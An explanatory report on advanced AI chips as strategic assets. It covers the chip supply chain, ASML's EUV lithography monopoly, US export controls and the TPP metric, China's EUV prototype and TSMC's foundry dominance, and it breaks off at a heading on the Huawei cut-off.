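# Advanced chips and computing power as strategic assets: lithography, fabrication, AI chips and the states that control them

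## How an AI chip is made, and what makes a supplier a chokepoint

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games, and most of those come from the American company Nvidia. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of these chips wired together in data centres, and also need large numbers of them to run the models for customers. The industry calls this computing power "compute", whether owned or rented.

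No country makes advanced AI chips by itself. Most of the design work happens in the United States, the most advanced lithography machines come from the Netherlands, most of the memory comes from South Korea, and a factory in Taiwan usually makes the processor. Companies divided the work this way because specialising was cheaper. Governments now also use this division to deny technology to rivals. The United States has gone furthest, with broad controls on the sale of AI chips to China since October 2022.

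The official reasons for the controls are military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, revised its 2022 controls a year later. The revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), links advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, through supercomputers and through AI models that help to design and use such systems. According to the rule, China wanted the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation to the list. Because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a military planning tool, BIS bases its restrictions mainly on quantity and use. Its 2026 restriction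 on remote access applies to "significant" volumes of compute and exempts the commercial recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, which it believes do not pose the same threat.

### From design software to data centre

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022 and has since become the usual yardstick for AI computing power. At the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on the H100 and closely related chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

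Work on such a chip begins when Nvidia's engineers describe in code what the circuit must do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns that code into a physical layout, checks that signals arrive on time, and produces the files the factory works from. For the H100, that meant placing 80 billion transistors, according to *H100*, a specification page from Tübingen ML Cloud, a German university computing service. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA dominate the EDA market. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85% and states that every advanced chip depends on their tools.

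Nvidia designs chips but owns no factory to make them. Voronoi's *Ranked* compares the five largest designers by the computing power of the chips they shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. Nvidia had about 65.5%. Google, which designs chips mainly for its own data centres, had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and China's Huawei about 3%.

Fabrication starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, lead the wafer market, and their rivals include GlobalWafers of Taiwan and Siltronic of Germany. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and places it in a lithography machine, which projects the pattern for one layer of the circuit onto the film. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use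 it. Coarser layers need only the older deep ultraviolet technology, in which ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan.

After the factory has washed away part of the film, an electrically charged gas etches the material that the film no longer covers. Other machines then deposit new layers of metal or insulator, and the wafer goes back to lithography. Repeating this cycle for dozens of layers takes about three months. Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in etching and deposition equipment. An H100 die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor, measures about 814 square millimetres, so one wafer has room for about sixty, some of which turn out faulty.

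The factory that does all this for Nvidia belongs to TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC makes the H100 on a 4 nm process (the number is a generation label and no longer measures any part of the chip). The ten largest foundries took in $53.49 billion between April and June 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's share of the market that quarter was 72.5%, according to the same research, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC 73% for the previous quarter, with Samsung of South Korea far behind. These shares depend on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to have only 44% in 2026, because IDC's wider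 category also counts companies that manufacture their own designs.

A processor this fast would sit idle much of the time if it had to fetch data from ordinary memory elsewhere on the circuit board. The H100 therefore has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the die. Three companies make almost all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to rounded figures from SamMobile (2026).

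Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory stacks so closely that they work as one device. TSMC does most of this too, using a technique it calls CoWoS, and according to Zeng it has raised its capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month. Packaging can be a bottleneck for the whole supply chain. IFP points out that Nvidia's older and newer chips compete for much of the same processor, memory and packaging capacity, so if supply is tight, making another H100 can mean making one fewer of a better chip.

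The packaged chips, often in groups of eight, go into servers with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble many of these machines, and the American companies Dell and Supermicro sell them under their own names. Most go to a handful of buyers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from five large designers and misses some owners.

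### Four tests for a chokepoint

High market shares are common throughout this chain, but a high share alone does not give a government power. A step is a chokepoint if whoever controls it can deny it to others. It must meet four conditions: it has few suppliers, buyers have no close substitute, a newcomer would need years to replace what the suppliers provide, and some government can legally order the suppliers to stop selling.

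*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a chokepoint by market share and the lack of alternatives. It argues that power is not proportional to market share. A state that controls 95% of an input leaves its target almost no alternatives, but at 85% the target has real options and the state's leverage "dissipates rapidly". The last few percentage points therefore matter more than all the rest, and a small rival supplier can reduce that leverage by more than its size would suggest.

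EUV lithography passes all four tests. ASML is the only supplier. The nearest substitute is to print a fine layer in several passes with an older machine, which adds cost and errors and becomes harder with each new generation of chips. A replacement would be slow to develop. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chips that depended on EUV reached the mass market only around 2019. ASML needs a Dutch licence to export the machines, and the US government also has some control over exports because the machines contain American parts.

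Ordinary memory, the DRAM in every phone and laptop, is not a chokepoint. Samsung (38%), SK hynix (25%) and Micron (24%) together held 87% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, but the fourth-largest supplier, CXMT, is Chinese, and its share had risen from 4% to 10% in a year. DRAM follows common industry standards, so for many purposes a Chinese computer maker that lost its Korean supplier could buy from a domestic one. No single government has direct authority over all the large suppliers either, since two are Korean, one is American and one is Chinese. A cut-off would still raise prices and cause shortages in China, because a company with a tenth of the world market could not quickly supply such a large country, but China would not be left without memory.

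Leading-edge foundry work falls between these two cases. TSMC's revenue share suggests near-total dependence, but Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, two quarters before TSMC's first was due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These launches alone do not make either company a substitute for TSMC. A customer leaving TSMC needs a factory with spare capacity and an acceptable yield (the proportion of chips that work), and Counterpoint Research still described better 2 nm yield as Samsung's main target.

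### Power at the hub of a network

The best-known explanation of how states came by this kind of power is *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that global networks spread power unevenly, contrary to the hopeful view that globalisation makes coercion unattractive because trade makes states depend on one another. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, large providers have lower costs, and a service often becomes more useful as more people join it, so over time a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and states discover afterwards that they can use the ones on their own territory as weapons.

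Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use the hub. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard can see every inmate. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example of both is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. The United States and its allies obtained data from SWIFT and had Iranian banks expelled from it.

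In their account, a state gains either power only if it has laws and agencies that can compel the company at the hub; having the hub on its territory is not enough. American agencies, for example, could collect enormous amounts of internet data from companies on American soil, but they had no comparable legal means of making those companies shut other countries out. Some markets have no hub. Oil has so many sellers that there is no single point of control. The fourth test comes from the need for legal authority over the hub, which explains why the same market share can give one country a great deal of power and another little.

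Their own objection to the theory is that the more a state uses its position, the more reason others have to build around it. They cite the US decision in 2018 to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers, which appears to have led Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. Clayton and colleagues, who used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, also found that Chinese firms responded to US semiconductor controls by raising their research and development at home. A more formal paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), concludes that a dominant state can gain from credibly promising to limit its own coercion, because the promise keeps other countries inside its network.

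How much this counts against chip controls is debatable. Clayton and colleagues illustrate their argument with payment systems, where they think an alternative with 10% of the market would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. China's economy is larger, and it needs more chips than a supplier with 10% of the market could provide. More research spending also may not lead to a working EUV machine. And China might have pursued self-sufficiency even without controls. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, four years before the ZTE case, and IFP expects that even generous sales of Nvidia chips would do little to deter Beijing from that goal. If that is right, restraint would do less to slow China's efforts than the theory implies. The objection to controls is strongest for products that can be replaced quickly, such as ordinary memory, and weakest for those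 that take a decade or more to replace.

### How a US export control works

An export control usually requires a seller to get a licence, the government's permission to ship, rather than banning sales outright. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its user and its use.

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code, and AI chips come under the code 3A090. To decide which chips belong there, officials need a number for how powerful a chip is. Earlier controls on computers had their own measures. *Back to Bits* (2025), a paper on how to compare computing hardware, traces them from "composite theoretical performance" in 1991 to "weighted teraflops" in 2006, which favoured the high-precision arithmetic of scientific computing. AI models need much less precision, and chips gain speed by working with shorter numbers. The present measure, total processing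 performance (TPP), allows for that:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The result is the sum over all the processing units on the chip, and if a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

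For the H100, Tübingen ML Cloud gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts only dense calculation, which halves the figure to 1,979. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of that, 989.5, and the chip's TPP score is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the H100 runs at half the speed, but each number is twice as long, so the score is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a designer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in a longer format. The H100's score is more than three times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule controls a chip on TPP alone. It is nearly ten times the 1,600 that applies to chips with high performance for their area, which seems to be the comparison behind IFP's statement that the H100 exceeds the thresholds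 "by almost 10x".

TPP doesn't measure how fast data move from memory to the processor. IFP notes that memory speed usually limits a chip when it runs a finished model, while raw processing power matters more in training. A chip can therefore score low on TPP and still be very useful.

Whether a chip needs an export licence also depends on its destination. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. Under the 2023 rule, an H100 needed a licence for D:5 and for two other groups of countries of concern, with exceptions for close partners. In November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion, the movement of controlled goods to someone not authorised to have them.

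A buyer may face restrictions even in an unrestricted country. BIS publishes the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods from anywhere within US jurisdiction without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019. A listed company may get around the list by setting up a new company under another name. For AI chips, BIS also treats a subsidiary in another country as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Controls on end use can also cover an otherwise acceptable buyer who has a forbidden purpose, such as building certain supercomputers. Exporters are responsible for noticing these problems, and BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that should make them ask more questions before shipping.

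When a sale meets the conditions, the seller applies for a licence. Under the 2023 rule, officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and a presumption of approval for most other buyers. An applicant for an AI chip licence must submit a purchase order and the total TPP of the shipment, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Licensing therefore has both of the effects Farrell and Newman describe, because the agency that can refuse a sale also learns who wants to buy and how much.

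The foreign direct product rule extends these US controls to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of particular US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Ordinary export law would have little power over an H100 shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Asia, because the chip can make that trip without passing through the United States. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American etching and inspection machines, and almost every advanced chip is designed with American software, so the rule covers most of the world's advanced chip production. The United States used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. The rule would not cover a factory that did without the American machines and software.

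## ASML and extreme ultraviolet lithography

ASML, based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes every EUV lithography machine on the market. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and Europe can buy them, but Chinese chipmakers cannot because the Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, has withheld the export licence since 2019. How much longer the restriction will matter depends on how soon China can build its own EUV machines.

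### How the machine works

The pattern that a lithography machine projects onto the wafer comes from a plate called the mask. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers estimate the limit with a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

feature size = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The feature size here is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer, and a wider cone carries finer detail. The factor k covers everything else, such as the film, the mask and the angle of the light. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a good result for a factory.

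| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature size with k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nm |
| Newest EUV ("High NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 7 nm |

Immersion machines reach a numerical aperture above 1 because they have water between the lens and the wafer. EUV optics have a much smaller aperture, but they can print finer features because the wavelength is about fourteen times shorter. A factory with only immersion machines has to print a layer in several passes to make features smaller than about 43 nm. Chinese factories have made considerable progress with this method.

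Ordinary lamps don't give enough light at 13.5 nm, so the machine makes its own from tin. A nozzle releases droplets of molten tin, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A much stronger pulse then turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. The lasers fire 50,000 times a second and heat the plasma to 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). A curved mirror collects the light, and hydrogen flowing over the mirror keeps most of the tin off its surface.

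Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so EUV machines send it through a vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, which together reflect about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), which is why so much of the engineering effort has gone into making the light source stronger.

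The mask is also a mirror. It carries the pattern for one layer at four times the final size, in a material that absorbs the light. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern and project it onto the wafer through a narrow slit. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions during the scan, so the machine exposes the pattern strip by strip. Then the wafer moves to the next position and the scan begins again.

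High-NA machines print finer lines than earlier EUV machines but expose only half the area at a time, about 429 square millimetres. An H100 die is nearly twice as large, so a chip of that size would need two exposures joined along a seam. TSMC has been cautious about buying these machines.

### How ASML came to be the only supplier

In the second half of the 1980s, researchers in Japan and at Bell Labs in the United States showed that mirrors could print patterns with light of such short wavelengths. Three laboratories of the US Department of Energy (Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley) took the work further, drawing on their experience with X-ray optics. Government money ran short in the mid-1990s. In 1997 Intel formed a consortium with AMD and Motorola called EUV LLC, which paid the laboratories about $250 million to continue in return for rights to the results.

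The consortium still needed companies that could build the machines. American manufacturers had by then lost most of the lithography market to Nikon and Canon of Japan. These two were the obvious partners on technical grounds, but the United States and Japan had quarrelled over chips for years. The US government had accused Japanese producers of selling memory chips below cost, and in 1987 it imposed 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics. Many in Washington did not want to give Japanese companies research that American taxpayers had funded.

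ASML was smaller than Nikon and Canon, and it was based in the Netherlands, which, unlike Japan, had no trade dispute with the United States over chips. Philips and the equipment maker ASM International had founded it in 1984. In 1999 the Energy Department agreed to let ASML join the EUV research consortium, after the company promised to do research in the United States and buy components there. Nikon and Canon did not join. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the main lithography company still American-owned. Nikon built EUV test machines in the 2000s but never brought one to market.

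Joining the consortium gave ASML a head start, but the company was still far from a monopoly. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two decades and billions of euros before the first commercial chips came out in 2019. For much of that time the light source was too weak to expose wafers at a useful speed.

ASML's largest customers helped to pay for EUV's long development. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of its shares for about €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research. They were competitors, but all of them wanted the technology and none could easily have paid for it alone. The following year ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company that was developing the light source, for nearly €2 billion. The mirrors come from Zeiss, the German optics company, which had worked with ASML since the 1980s. In 2016 ASML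 paid €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss's semiconductor business, partly to fund the optics for High NA.

### What a rival would have to reproduce

An EUV machine has about 100,000 components, according to *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026). ASML buys most of them from specialists, and some have only one source. Trumpf of Germany supplies the laser that vaporises the tin. Zeiss takes months to make a single mirror, and says that if the mirror were the size of Germany, no bump on it would be higher than about a tenth of a millimetre. A newcomer would have to find or create equivalents for all these suppliers as well as build the machine.

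Owning an EUV machine would not be enough to copy it. Much of what ASML knows is practical, such as how to keep the tin droplets on course for months or realign the mirrors after a repair, and engineers learn it mostly by doing the work. ASML lets only selected employees see its EUV knowledge. People close to China's EUV project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff.

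ASML also learns from the faults and repairs of machines it has already sold, because its own engineers maintain them in customers' factories. It counts 314 EUV machines in use worldwide. Servicing and upgrades for machines of all types brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. A newcomer has no such repair record, and no commercial chipmaker would want to run an expensive factory on a machine without one.

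This last barrier is lower for China than for an ordinary competitor, because the state and Huawei, the country's leading technology company, can ensure that factories use domestic machines. Huawei is already funding Chinese lithography companies and pushing their older-technology machines into the factories of SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Factory use can improve machines that perform badly, as long as somebody pays for the faulty chips.

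Reuters puts the price of an EUV machine at around $250 million, and a High-NA machine costs about $400 million. ASML sells roughly fifty EUV machines a year. Its EUV revenue rose 39% in 2025 because it sold more machines and charged more for them, according to management in an earnings call transcript on Equibles. It ended the year with an order backlog of €38.8 billion, more than its total 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. In July 2026, ASML (2026) raised its sales forecast for the year to between €43 billion and €45 billion.

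ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). The company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, but its customers keep asking for more. ASML warned that it could not keep up with demand from AI (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*, 2026).

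Export controls on EUV machines do little to reduce ASML's research funding at the moment, because other customers will buy any machine that China cannot. The common objection that export controls deprive the restricted company of research money would be stronger if the AI boom ended and ASML had machines to spare.

### The 2019 licence decision

EUV machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries on exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. ASML therefore needs permission from the Dutch government to ship one outside the European Union. In 2018 a Chinese chipmaker, which the press widely identified as SMIC, ordered a machine, and the Dutch government issued a licence. That same year, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop the sale.

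American officials first looked for a way to block the EUV machine's export to China under their own law. The United States claims authority over a foreign-made product bound for China if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. Officials checked whether the machine exceeded that threshold and apparently found that it did not. They also had some control over the parts themselves, since ASML's light source came from San Diego and parts exported from the United States must comply with US export law. The broader version of the foreign direct product rule, which later covered the chips TSMC made for Huawei, did not yet exist.

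So senior American officials repeatedly lobbied Dutch ministers, and when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they shared intelligence on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch licence expired around that time without a shipment. As of January 2020 the Dutch government had not issued a new one, according to Wccftech's *ASML May Have Shipped Banned Machine To China Says US Government*, which cites Reuters. The sale could not go ahead while the application went unanswered, so the government did not need to announce a ban or change a law.

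The decision fits Farrell and Newman's argument that a state needs legal authority over the company at the hub. That authority belonged mainly to the Netherlands, and the United States got the result it wanted by influencing an ally. The result has held through several Dutch governments, but it has always depended on their agreement. When the United States wanted limits on ASML's older DUV machines, it had to negotiate again, and the Netherlands tightened those limits from September 2023.

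### The June 2026 allegation

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leadership in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. According to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one. The Dutch foreign ministry told them that all equipment on the European and national control lists needs a licence, and that it enforces this policy very strictly.

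The US government has published no evidence that a machine reached China. It had raised similar suspicions before, also without evidence, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg made the narrower claim that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including specialised transport equipment, and was not acting in good faith. They declined to provide documents, citing the sensitivity of the information, and did not say they had proof that a complete machine had reached China.

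After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML put its answer in a document, which it passed around Washington under the title "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China", according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). In the document, which Bloomberg reviewed, ASML accounts for 314 machines in use and 26 that customers have taken out of service, none of them in China. The company writes that it can automatically detect when a machine loses its connection or behaves abnormally, and that customers cannot move one without its help.

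The physical facts support ASML on this point. A machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tonnes, so moving it takes several cargo planes and a team of specialists to dismantle and reassemble it. It would then need spare parts and regular servicing. A chipmaker that secretly gave up a machine would also risk losing access to all its others.

However, the figures come from ASML, which has an interest in the answer. Remote monitoring also works best for machines that are switched on, so the 26 retired machines are harder to account for. Investigators could check where each of them went and whether all its parts went to the same place. They could also compare serial numbers with those of machines on factory floors, since only a handful of companies own EUV machines, and check air freight records, orders for spare parts and the travel of service engineers. If a machine in China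 were producing chips for sale, analysts could buy the chips and examine their finest layers under an electron microscope for signs of EUV printing.

The two sides may also have been talking about different things. ASML's denial covers parts "specially designed" for EUV, which might not include parts that also fit older machines. Reuters had reported six months earlier that China was taking components from older ASML machines and buying others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. The public evidence suggests that China is much more likely to have obtained some useful parts than a complete working machine. American intelligence may also have mistaken signs of China's own prototype for an ASML machine, although no official has said so.

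### China's attempt to build one

Most of what outsiders know about the prototype comes from a December 2025 Reuters report, which relies largely on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. Reuters supported parts of the report with patent filings, recruitment documents and auction listings. According to the two people, a team of former ASML engineers completed the machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor. It was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. It still had not made any chips in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

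China began recruiting semiconductor experts working abroad in 2019, the year the Dutch licence lapsed. It offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, along with help buying a home. One recruit from ASML received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former colleagues in the laboratory, who were also using aliases. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light source technology, now leads a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes across the country. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while cameras film their desks.

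ASML has had little success in stopping the flow of knowledge. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and continues to work in Beijing with government support, according to court documents that Reuters cites. European privacy law also limits how far ASML can track former employees.

The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes. The Changchun Institute of Optics brought EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which allowed the machine to start operating, but the optics still need a lot of work. Stanciuc reports that even China's leading DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML. China therefore seems not to have mastered the easier optics of the previous generation either.

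The light source is the other large problem. Chinese media describe two teams developing sources in parallel, according to Asia Times. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed a laser-based prototype that produces a little over 15 watts. The company claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and expects to bring the source to market in three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main difficulties. ASML's sources had comparable power in the early 2010s and did not reach the 250 watts it wanted for mass production until 2017.

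The same month, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Part of this openness may be political. In Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China wanted to convince the United States that its restrictions were pointless. In the same article, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to research projects that need to show results to keep their state funding. Ahn also said that China had announced an advanced DUV machine a few years earlier, but that he had not yet heard of a factory using it in mass production.

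Estimates of when China will succeed differ by many years. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The experts Jo cites doubt that China can build a viable machine within the next decade. ASML took 18 years to get from a prototype to commercial chips, which supports the longer estimates, but it spent many of those years finding out whether the technology could work. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis who once worked for ASML, argues that China will succeed eventually and has the advantage of knowing that the technology works.

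Some of the disagreement is about what would count as success. A commercial factory needs a fast machine, but China, which cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, may settle for a slow one. One of ASML's earlier production models exposed about 125 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source, so a 15-watt source might expose seven or eight. An H100 needs around fifteen EUV layers. At that rate, one machine running nonstop could finish the EUV layers of about twelve wafers a day, enough for roughly 700 H100-sized chips before subtracting defective ones. These figures hold only if the mirrors are as good as Zeiss's and the machine never stops, and China is still far from achieving either.

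## TSMC, Taiwan and control over whose chips are made

TSMC owns more of ASML's EUV machines than any other company. Designers who want the most advanced chips in large numbers mostly have to order them from TSMC, so a government that can control whom TSMC supplies can prevent a designer's chips from being made. The United States did this to Huawei in 2020. Governments that depend on TSMC also worry about this concentration, because most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

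### How Taiwan built the foundry

Until the late 1980s, most chip companies manufactured their own designs. A designer without a factory had to rent spare capacity from one of them. That manufacturer put its own chips first and often competed with its customer.

Taiwan's government began trying to start a chip industry in the 1970s. In 1976 its Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a state-funded laboratory, licensed an ageing manufacturing process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. In 1985 ministers recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run ITRI, and soon asked him to plan a chip company. Chang thought Taiwan was weak in chip design and marketing but good at manufacturing, so he proposed a company that would only manufacture. TSMC started in 1987 in a plant owned by ITRI. The state's development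 fund put up about 48% of the money, and Philips provided about 28% and a technology licence. Ministers pressed reluctant Taiwanese business families to supply the rest.

TSMC does not sell chips of its own design, so designers could hand over their plans without helping a competitor. New companies such as Nvidia, founded in 1993, could start up without paying for a factory, and their orders helped TSMC pay for its next one. Taiwan's government continued to support TSMC with tax breaks and land in science parks, and still owns about 6% of the company.

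### Why most rivals dropped out

A leading-edge fab cost a few hundred million dollars in the late 1980s and now costs $20 billion or more. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明*. Samsung, the second-largest foundry, took in $3.26 billion from contract manufacturing in the second quarter of 2026, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. At that rate, TSMC's planned spending is nearly five times Samsung's annual foundry sales. Samsung can also draw on profits from memory chips, but few other companies have a similar second source of money.

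Large volumes also help a manufacturer to reduce defects. A simple formula estimates the yield:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die in square centimetres, D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and e is about 2.718. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of 1 cm² has a yield of 82%, but an H100 die, at 8.14 cm², has a yield of only 20%. Of the sixty or so on a wafer, about twelve would work. If the factory halves its defects, the phone chip's yield rises to 90%, while the H100's more than doubles to 44%, or about 27 dies. (The real figures are better, because Nvidia sells H100s with some circuits switched off and can therefore use many dies that have a defect.)

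Engineers find the causes of defects by processing wafers and studying what failed, so the company with the most orders usually learns fastest. TSMC has tended to begin each new process with phone chips, above all Apple's, which are small enough to be profitable while defects are still common. By the time it makes large AI chips on the same process, it has already learned from making millions of small ones.

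More than twenty companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, and most stopped over the next two decades. In 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its loss-making chip factories. Three years later GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process, and UMC, Taiwan's other large foundry, also stopped pursuing the newest generations. Intel brought its 10 nm process into volume production about three years late and in 2020 announced that its next process would also be late. Samsung kept introducing new processes but struggled with yield, and in 2022 Nvidia and Qualcomm moved important products from Samsung to TSMC.

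TSMC had 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). TSMC's share of the most advanced work is higher but harder to measure. The common claim that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips goes back to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. The report put Taiwan's share of the world's capacity below 10 nm at 92% in 2019.

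Revenue figures give a rough check on TSMC's share of advanced foundry work. SETN's *快訊／大盤迎轉機？* reports that advanced processes, which TSMC defines as 7 nm and below, brought in 79% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the proportion was similar in the second quarter, when 蘇 puts TSMC's revenue at nearly $40.2 billion, the company earned about $32 billion from these processes. Samsung and SMIC, its two closest rivals, together took in a little over $6 billion from all their foundry work. Even if all of that work was advanced, TSMC had about 84% of advanced foundry work (32 ÷ 38), and its share was higher if some was not. This estimate leaves out the processors that Intel makes for itself.

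### The Huawei cut-off

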